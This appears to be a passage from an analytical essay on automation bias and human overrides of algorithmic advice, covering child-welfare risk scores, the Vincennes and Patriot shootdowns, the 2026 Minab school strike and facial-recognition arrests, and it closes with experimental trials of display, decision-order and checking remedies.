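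People may also disagree with a score, without missing facts or bias, because it measures something other than what they are deciding. The Allegheny tool predicts events over the next two years, while workers there said they mainly judged whether a child was safe now. A worker could fully believe a high score and still see nothing in the call that justified an investigation. The same difficulty, known as the omitted-payoff problem, arises in courts. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant for a grave crime may be punishing him rather than predicting that he will reoffend.

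To separate these explanations, an agency could ask workers to record their decision, how likely they think the predicted outcome is, and any important facts the model lacks, all before they see the score. Workers could not then have invented those facts as an excuse after seeing the score. The agency could check whether the model really lacked each fact, and whether workers gave it the same weight when the score agreed with them. The probability estimates would also show whether a worker disagreed with the prediction or only with its relevance.

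Workers can object sincerely and still be mistaken, so the agency would still need to know whether the facts they cite predict what happens to children with the same score. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment could learn the true price of every practice house, but agencies seldom have such complete information.

### Outcomes observed only for some cases

Allegheny's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the county cannot investigate them all. When it screens out a report, it doesn't learn what an investigation would have found. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It also affects courts, which can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him.

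Suppose that 200 families have a score of 19. Workers investigate 120 of them and find serious harm in 36. They screen out the other 80 because they believe that the score is misleading:

| | Harm among the 120 investigated | Harm among the 80 screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' extra knowledge is sound | 36 (30 per cent) | 4 (5 per cent) |
| Workers are only protecting their first view | 36 (30 per cent) | 24 (30 per cent) |

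The agency observes only the first column, which is the same in both cases. A researcher who assumes that screened-out families have the same rate of harm as investigated families with the same score is also assuming that the workers' knowledge adds nothing to the score. If she instead counts every family with no further report as safe, she assumes that the workers were right.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information when cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. Suppose a strict and a lenient supervisor each receive 100 similar families. The strict supervisor investigates 90 and finds harm in 27, while the lenient one investigates 60. If the lenient supervisor finds harm in 26, the 30 extra families that the strict one investigated included only about one case of harm, so the lenient supervisor chose well which families not to investigate. If she finds harm in 18,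 the extra families included about nine cases. That is 30 per cent, the same rate as among the families she investigated, so her choices were no better than chance.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in this way. The method assumes that the strict supervisor would investigate every family that the lenient one would, and it provides no evidence about the ten families that even the strict one screens out. Kleinberg and colleagues had to try a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

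Another solution is to use an outcome that is recorded whether or not the agency investigates. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in child protection and linked the agency's files to statewide hospital records. Workers with access to a risk score consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions, and access reduced later hospitalisations for conditions associated with maltreatment. The score drew only on records workers could already open, so it seems to have helped them use information they had.

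Eiermann (2024) found less benefit in a study of more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. Risk tools did not reduce the likelihood of later confirmed maltreatment, and their effects varied by county. An agency can confirm maltreatment only if it investigates, so a tool that directs more attention to a family may lead to more confirmations even if harm has not increased. Removal from home is a similarly flawed outcome measure. One Allegheny call screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

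Hospital records avoid that problem, but they can't show whether a particular override was right. If workers investigate a family and prevent an injury, the records will look the same as if the child had never been in danger. The experiment shows that access to the score helped on average, but workers could still have made many bad overrides as well as many good ones.

### Minutes instead of seconds

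Douglas County's teams spent between 1 and 40 minutes on each report, and 12 on average. Two Allegheny supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six and a half minutes, while explaining their reasoning to researchers. Participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' simulated emergencies had 30 seconds after each report, and the operator aboard the warship has one minute.

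Workers can use the extra minutes to check a score or to argue against it. In Allegheny County, they had time to open the original records, which probably helped them when the scores were wrong. Teams in Douglas County had time to look for reasons to reject scores they didn't like, as Edwards and Smith's participants did with unwelcome arguments.

Child-welfare workers may rely more on an algorithm's score when they are in a hurry. One Allegheny call screener said she usually followed the score more when she was rushed. This is consistent with the pathology experiments, but it is a single remark.

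The settings differ in when the advice arrives as well as in how much time people have, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. Caseworkers in Douglas County and participants in the simulated emergencies usually formed a view before they saw a recommendation, and both groups mostly kept that view, even though they had very different amounts of time. The warship operator sees the label "probable hostile" from the start. She also has less chance to correct a mistake, since a caseworker who wrongly screens out a report may get a second call about the same child, but a crew cannot undo a missile strike on an airliner.

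## Accident and incident inquiries

The invented warship in the earlier examples resembles a real one, the American cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that a military database still listed as a military site. American police have also arrested innocent people after facial-recognition software matched them to images of a suspect.

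| Case | What the system showed | What people believed | What was missing | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft | A fighter was descending to attack | The airliner's delay, and its radio calls to controllers | Under four minutes for the captain |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | An incoming missile | The same | A reply to the identification signal | About a minute |
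| Minab, 2026 | A military facility | The same | A 2019 note that the site had changed | Days, for more than 1,000 targets |
| Facial-recognition arrests | A possible match | The person matched was the culprit | Alibis that nobody checked | Days to months |

Official reports exist for the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, and most of what is known about the arrests comes from lawsuits and journalists.

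### USS Vincennes: a climb reported as a descent

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. The airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, had also taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both Iranian fighters and civil aircraft.

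Two mistakes then made it seem more likely that the aircraft was a fighter. A sailor picked up a military transponder code and linked it to the aircraft. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor's equipment was still pointed at the airfield. The crew also checked a schedule of civil flights but did not match the aircraft, which had left 27 minutes late, to a flight on it. The schedule did not show the delay, much like the list of flights in the invented case.

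AEGIS, the ship's combat system, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, but crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed. Fogarty's team attributed this to "scenario fulfillment". Once convinced that the aircraft was a fighter, the sailor relaying the information seemed to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

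This is the best-known official finding of anything like assimilation bias, but it doesn't quite fit the definition. The operator in the invented case accepts that the aircraft is climbing and reinterprets the climb, whereas the Vincennes crew reported the opposite of the recorded data. The error therefore arose when someone read or passed on the altitude, before anyone had to explain it. The display made such an error easier because it showed the altitude as a number on a small screen, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. A sailor had to compare successive readings during a battle to tell.

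Some later analysts have proposed an explanation in which the crew did not distort the data. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. When their systems merged the two tracks, the airliner kept the frigate's number, and the Vincennes's number was later assigned to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's actual altitude instead of the airliner's. Investigators also had to rely partly on the memories of sailors who by then knew they had helped to kill 290 civilians, and such memories are poor evidence of what each sailor had seen on his screen.

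Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. The first claim agrees with the official findings, but the second is probably too strong. The airliner was sending a type of transponder code that civil aircraft use but military aircraft can also send. Kahn and colleagues also say that operators who identify aircraft manually have to assign the identity from speed, location and transponder signals. The crew therefore had the evidence for a civil flight on their screens, but they did not overrule the system, because it had not clearly identified the flight as civilian.

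The official report also describes how the captain of the Sides, who followed the same aircraft at the same time, judged that it was not a threat. His reasons included that it would not pass close to his ship and that he thought an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. A careful officer could therefore reach the right decision without knowing that the aircraft was an airliner. This does not show that bias caused the different decision on the Vincennes, because that ship was in a gun battle and the aircraft was flying towards it.

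### What an unanswered warning meant

The two ships broadcast repeated radio warnings, and the aircraft did not answer. The crew of the Vincennes took its silence as a sign of hostile intent. An attacker would probably stay silent, but many airliners would also stay silent in these circumstances.

Most of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. Those on the civil distress frequency were addressed to an unidentified aircraft and described it by its ground speed, which differs from the airspeed pilots see on their instruments. The pilots were talking normally to air traffic controllers on other frequencies, which the Vincennes was not equipped to monitor, so the ship's crew heard nothing from them.

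Suppose that 95 per cent of attackers ignore a warning, and that airliner crews who hear one and know it is meant for them ignore it only 5 per cent of the time. If a captain who is 50 per cent sure of an attack assumes that every airliner crew hears and understands the warning, he will treat silence as 19 times as likely from an attacker and become 95 per cent sure. But if only one airliner crew in five does so, 81 per cent of airliners will stay silent. Silence is then only about 1.17 times (0.95/0.81) as likely from an attacker, and he should be only 54 per cent sure.

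Treating the silence as strong evidence of an attack was omitted-evidence bias. Asking which frequency the warnings were on might have prevented it.

According to the official report, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was also directing the fight with the Iranian boats. The inquiry blamed stress, fixation on the task and distorted data. These explanations are plausible, but one incident cannot show how the crew would have read the same display with more time or without the battle.

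### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and guides its own missiles to the targets its crew or software selects. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it identifies threats and a person has to order the engagement.

Cummings used the Patriot missile system as an example of automation bias in her 2004 paper, writing that operators had about ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She dated the Iraq War to 2004, but it began in March 2003. On the night of 22–23 March that year, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

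The figure of ten seconds also conflicts with the British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, which found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Ten seconds may refer to another interval, or to the F/A-18, but it should not be given as the time available in both cases. "Veto" may also be the wrong word. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on an incorrectly identified track. A crew has to act to confirm an engagement, whereas it may fail to veto one simply because it ran out of time.

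The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path met the criteria for one. The battery sent it an electronic identification signal and received no reply. The British board thought the Tornado's own equipment had probably failed. The battery had also not loaded one set of identification codes, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore had little access to what other units knew about friendly aircraft in the area.

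The Patriot crew again read silence as hostile, and again the missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy targets in the war at about 4,000 to one. Suppose that identification fails for 1 per cent of friendly aircraft and that an enemy missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile, but a silent object is still 40 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft. If identification fails for 10 per cent of friendly aircraft, it is 400 times as likely. The crew had other evidence, and few friendly aircraft flew towards a battery on a path like a missile's, so the true odds of a friendly aircraft were lower. But the flight path would have had to be very strong evidence to make a missile the more likely explanation.

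Both services taught their crews to treat a missing identification reply as a sign of threat. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, which warns that identification equipment may be faulty and advises getting other aircraft to look at the contact. But if there is no time for that and no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows this rule isn't necessarily biased, but the rule itself may be, because it treats a missing reply the same way however often the equipment fails.

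The Defense Science Board attributed the Patriot incidents to a series of human and machine failures, and criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Kahn and colleagues cite other researchers who blame automation bias more directly. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and training relied on rote drills. Operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

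A crew trained in this way may follow the system because it trusts the classification, has orders to do so, or has no better information. The outcome is the same whatever the reason, just as Allegheny call screeners who followed scores to avoid writing explanations produced the same outcome as if they had trusted the scores. An inquiry can establish what the crew was taught, but not how much weight any one operator gave the classification when confirming the shot.

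Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which organised the Patriot around the system's decisions, with the Navy, which organised AEGIS around human ones. Each approach led to a disaster. The Patriot crew in Iraq accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes in the Gulf had correct data but reported something different. Advice to trust the system less would have helped the Patriot crew but might have made matters worse on the Vincennes. A few incidents are not enough to establish which policy is safer, because nobody has counted how often each kind of crew faced a comparable decision and got it right.

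### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher, including Lawfare's count of at least 175.

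The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite imagery, in which a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility on the day of the strike.

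The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and that its replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to it. Staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

The site then went through a chain of reviewers, which The New Indian Express lists as intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders. It reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Such a chain protects much less than it appears to if everyone in it relies on the same record. Checking whether a strike on a naval facility is lawful, for example, won't reveal that the facility is a school. Suppose that each of five reviewers would miss a wrong classification one time in ten.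 If they work from independent evidence, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all read the same outdated entry, they may all miss it nearly as often as one reviewer would.

Published accounts disagree about whether the evidence was missing or misread. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. If reviewers saw only those images, this was a case of omitted evidence. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery, which suggests that they had the evidence. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the walls and playground were already there. Either the images were older than reported, or they lacked the detail or coverage to show a school, or people saw the changes and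 still took the site for a base. Only the last could be assimilation bias, and nobody has published evidence of what the reviewers thought they were looking at.

### The dispute over AI's part in the strike

Planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff choose and rank targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

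None of this establishes that software picked the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

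Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, make the fullest case against blaming AI. They said the compound was a fixed site, so the military would have had it on a list that people had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, they said, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. People would also have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for software to compare new and old images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

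Whoever was to blame, that last safeguard was weak because the software that could have detected the changes would be used only if someone already suspected a change. Reviewers who were confident in the classification had no reason to ask for the comparison, so the check was least likely to happen when everyone had made the same mistake.

In Bloomberg's later account, which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, AI played a larger but still indirect part. According to Hindustan Times, which relayed the account, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

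These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People may have created the bad record, and others may have failed to question it because they thought Maven would flag it. If Palantir's description is right, Maven was not checking for outdated records, so the lack of an alert gave no information about the site. The staff would then have made an omission error by relying on an alert that the system was not designed to give. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. That suggests the earlier version did this less well or not at all, though it isn't an admission that the software caused the strike.

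Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures rather than creating them. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, with or without AI. The published accounts don't establish how much difference Maven made, because they don't show whether reviewers without it would have looked at the site more closely. Most of their sources are also anonymous or have an interest in the answer. Albergotti's conclusion in March that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" was premature, because the inquiry had barely begun.

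No one can yet check these accounts against the official findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months and that officials intended to hold back the report until after the elections. As of 22 November, officials had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic.

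Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding concerns legal responsibility and does not depend on whether the reviewers were biased, badly informed or too few.

Haste probably contributed. According to the New Indian Express, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, and Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the site. The deadline may explain why nobody compared new images with old ones that week, but not why the record had stayed wrong since at least 2019, through several reviews done without wartime deadlines.

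### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Police who use facial recognition usually have far more time than a military crew. The software compares a face, often from security video, with a database of photographs and returns a list of candidates. The candidates are leads for an investigation, and the culprit may not be in the database.

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019, the Michigan State Police ran an image from the shop's video through facial-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft then picked Williams out of six photographs. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work when the theft took place and had posted a video from his car, but nobody had asked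 him where he was.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, less than three weeks after a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the security video did not look pregnant. In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation found that police had failed to check alibis in six of the eight wrongful arrests then known to have been made in the United States after facial recognition matches.

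The photographs shown to witnesses may have made detectives more confident than they should have been. Suppose that a software match is right 30 per cent of the time, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time. If she picks the suspect, a detective should become 72 per cent sure. But the software chose this suspect because he looks like the person in the video, and the witness is responding to the same resemblance, so her choice is not independent of the match. If the resemblance leads witnesses to pick innocent suspects 40 per cent of the time, the detective should be only 39 per cent sure.

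An alibi doesn't depend on what anyone looks like, so it could reveal an error that the software and the witness share. Detectives who gather another identification but don't check the alibi are running the kind of positive test Klayman and Ha described. This looks like confirmation bias in the search for evidence, though the belief they were protecting probably came from the software.

These arrests show that this kind of error can occur without extreme time pressure. A larger case described by Kahn and colleagues also suggests this. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted despite substantial evidence that the system was in error. The prosecutions took place over many years, and accepting them meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

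A detective with weeks to solve a case may still be short of time because of dozens of other cases, and accounts of the arrests seldom record the detective's caseload. Even so, asking a suspect where he was takes minutes, so a heavy workload is a weak excuse for not asking in a case that lasted 15 months. Haste may still make such errors more frequent, but testing this would require error rates, which a collection of cases cannot provide.

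### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know how an incident ended, and this affects how they judge the people involved. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care described in a set of medical cases. Two versions of each case were identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

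Hindsight can distort some findings more than others. The altitudes recorded by the Vincennes would be the same whoever had been aboard the aircraft, but the judgement that the ship's crew should have noticed the climb is more vulnerable. A reader who knows that the aircraft was an airliner finds the relevant number at once, while the crew had to pick it out from everything else on their screens. Similarly, the 2019 note about Minab stands out to readers who know what happened later, but its importance was harder to see among the other remarks analysts logged that year.

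Inquiries also begin only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that in 100 encounters, a warship's crew believes an aircraft is hostile and dismisses a reading that contradicts this. In 95 of them, the aircraft is hostile and the reading was misleading. In the other five, it is an airliner, and the crew shoots it down. Investigators will study the five and find a dismissed reading every time. They may conclude that dismissing such readings is disastrous, although it led to the right decision 95 per cent of the time. Whether five downed airliners are acceptable is a separate question, but investigators can't consider it without the other 95 cases.

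Those cases would also show the harm caused by the opposite mistake, failing to act against a real threat. When an Iraqi jet attacked USS Stark in 1987, the crew did not defend the ship, and 37 sailors died. The Navy's inquiry faulted the ship's officers for doing too little. A year later, the captain of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Reading the inquiry into only one of these disasters would push the next crew towards the mistake made in the other.

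The Minab case lacks a comparison with the other targets on the list. More than 1,000 sites were struck in the first day, and The Decoder reports that target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old during the campaign in Syria. Some outdated entries will have described sites that had not changed, and relying on them would have led to a correct strike and no inquiry. An audit of a random sample of the targets could show how often the records were wrong and how often reviewers caught the errors. The facial-recognition cases were selected differently, becoming public because the charges collapsed and the people sued or spoke to reporters. Cases in which an innocent person pleaded guilty, or a detective checked an alibi and dropped the suspect, may never be counted.

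Records of the same behaviour ending harmlessly sometimes survive. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who tested its Autopilot driving system shortly before its first fatal crash in the United States in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in the fatal crash, who had been watching a film, had also stopped paying attention to the road, but only his journey led to an investigation.

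## Trials of remedies

Designers can try to reduce these errors by changing what a system displays, when it gives advice, how easy the advice is to check, or how people reason about it. Most of these changes take up some of the user's time, so a remedy that works for an analyst with an afternoon may not help the operator aboard the warship, who has one minute.

### Changing what is shown

One remedy is to withhold the recommendation, so that users have no answer to confirm. In the missile experiment, people did better with filtered lists than with ranked ones when the recommendation was wrong, but summaries without recommendations brought no clear benefit in simulated emergencies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested a more ambitious design, hypothesis-driven support, which helps people explore the evidence and its ambiguities and leaves the conclusion to them.

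The 290 online participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The sets included misleading words that suggested a false theme. One group worked alone, and the other four used different versions of a simulated AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each person did ten practice trials with feedback, then ten without it.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at the kinds of error people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a judgement. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone distinguishes real cases from false ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence she needs before she says "yes". If H is the share of real cases she detects and F is the share of false cases she wrongly accepts, then

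d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A lower criterion means she accepts weaker evidence.

Suppose that the operator classifies 100 attackers and 100 airliners with a sensitivity of 2:

| Criterion | Attackers called hostile | Airliners called hostile | Total errors |
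|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 11 | 34 |
| −0.25 | 89 | 23 | 34 |

She is equally accurate in both rows, but with the lower criterion she would fire on twice as many airliners. A trial that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

In the experiment, every design that included a recommendation lowered the criterion:

| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
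| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Once people had seen a recommendation, letting them explore alternatives did not restore the criterion. This result is discouraging for designers who hope to keep the recommendation and add a tool for questioning it.

The evidence for removing the recommendation is weaker than it appears, because Benk and Miller don't report a direct test of the plain recommendation against exploration without a recommendation. If the groups were about the same size, the difference of 0.10 between them has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could be due to chance. The difference between exploration and a recommendation with an explanation is much too large to be due to chance.

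The lower criterion may also not have been a bias. The model's baseline was 1.16, the score of someone who detects only 25 per cent of real themes and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false ones. If that describes a typical participant, people without AI were extremely cautious, and the recommendations made them slightly less so. This would be harmful in a criminal investigation, where a false accusation has serious consequences, but might be an improvement elsewhere.

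A lower criterion also does not show that people accepted weaker evidence. If this cautious participant copied one answer in ten from a system that correctly classified 70 per cent of both real and false themes, her measured criterion would fall to about 0.99. That fall is nearly as large as the whole effect of the plain recommendation, although she would have applied her old standard to the other nine cases. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing her answers when the system recommended "yes" and when it recommended "no".

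Participants averaged 48.5 seconds per decision with exploration and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, but exploration did not significantly improve their accuracy.

A similar choice of display arises when ice forms on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall but call for nearly opposite responses, and pilots often can't see the tailplane. In one simulator experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches. A third had no aid, a third had a status display that showed where the ice was, and a third had a command display that recommended what to do. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

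Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. In one comparison, the stall rate was 30 per cent without the aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. At those rates, pilots using an aid that was accurate 70 per cent of the time would stall in 39 per cent of cases. The aid would have to be accurate more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce stalls.

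Wrong information did the most harm when it appeared on the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. This supports using status displays for unreliable systems. But a status display also presents a conclusion, so a pilot who reads "wing ice" when the ice is on the tail will probably choose the wrong recovery even if the screen gives her no instructions.

The researchers suggested that a command display might still be better when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. That is plausible, but they did not compare the displays under different time limits.

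A system can also show users how far to trust it in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence in its own performance. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

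Knowing an aid's overall reliability is not enough for a pilot to decide when to follow it. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 50 per cent in the rest, while the pilot alone is right 65 per cent of the time in both. If she knows only that the aid is right 70 per cent of the time overall, she should always follow it. If she can tell the two kinds of case apart, she should follow it only when its confidence is high and otherwise rely on her own judgement, which will make her right 77.5 per cent of the time.

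The reversals are among the most useful results in this literature because the pilots gave up a course of action they had already begun. They may have done so because the aid's confidence fell rather than because they interpreted the aircraft's behaviour more fairly. The reason hardly matters for safety, but if it was the fall in confidence, the remedy works only for problems the system can detect.

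### Changing the order

Designers can also withhold the advice until the user has recorded her own judgement. She then can't take her hypothesis from the system, and her employer has a record of what she thought without it. But she may become attached to her answer and either treat the advice as confirmation or explain it away.

The best-known trial in favour of deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 online participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. Together, these three designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often. People disliked the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. Because the main result combines all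 three designs, it is only partial evidence for deciding first.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) better isolates the effect of order. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI findings shown either from the start or only after they had entered a provisional reading. Those who entered a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and the extra step did not make them slower.

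Deciding first made the radiologists less reliant on the AI but no better at judging when to follow it. Their reluctance to consult a colleague is worrying, because a disagreement between a doctor and an AI is a good reason to ask someone else. This reluctance suggests that recording an answer can discourage further checking.

Barbara O'Brien's *Prime Suspect* (2009) provides more direct evidence of that danger, though it did not involve software. Participants read a mock police file, and some had to name a suspect partway through. Those who did showed more confirmation bias than people who named nobody until they had read the whole file. The measures of bias included how participants interpreted the evidence and which leads they wanted to follow.

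In Momsen and colleagues' experiment on customer orders, people opened a decision aid more often after they had made their own choice. The Douglas County caseworkers, who also decided first, almost never changed their minds when they saw a risk score. Deciding first may stop people from using advice even though they still seem to look at it.

Whether this is good depends on who is right when the user and the system disagree. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, the user was right in only 5 of 20 disagreements, so a design that encouraged her to keep her own answer would make her less accurate. If the system often lacks facts that she has, the same design could prevent serious mistakes.

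*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which the timing of a system's support affected how satisfied people were with their hiring decisions and how capable they felt. Feeling satisfied and capable gives staff a reason to accept a design, but it isn't evidence that they make better decisions.

A possible compromise is to ask the operator for observations before the advice and for a verdict only afterwards. She would first enter "climbing, on the civil air route" instead of "hostile". She would record her observations before the advice could influence them, and she would have no conclusion to defend. O'Brien's result makes this promising, but none of these trials tested it. The extra step would also take time, and in the medication experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure were already slower when they had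 to decide before seeing the advice.

### Changing the checking

People check less when checking leads to more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants, who reviewed figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table of greenhouse-gas emissions and judged whether a value given for one year and category was correct. Half could reject a value with one click, while the others also had to enter the right one.

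Participants who had to supply a correction let more errors through but rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

The unchanged accuracy does not rule out an increase in missed errors. Of the seven tables that counted towards the score, four had wrong values and three had right ones. Suppose that the extra work reduces rejections of wrong values by 5 percentage points and rejections of right values by 10. Accuracy will rise by (3 × 10 − 4 × 5)/7, or about 1.4 points, even though more errors reach the final data. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, the same change would raise accuracy by more than 9 points. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch errors should therefore measure the errors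 they miss as well as their overall accuracy.

Many workplaces make rejecting an algorithm's output more work than accepting it. Allegheny County, for example, required call screeners to explain why they overrode the highest risk scores. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the algorithm's values and another correct them. This would remove the incentive to accept a value just to avoid the extra work, but they did not test it.

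A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. Lack of effort may not have been the main obstacle. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented values and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't find those errors by trying harder.

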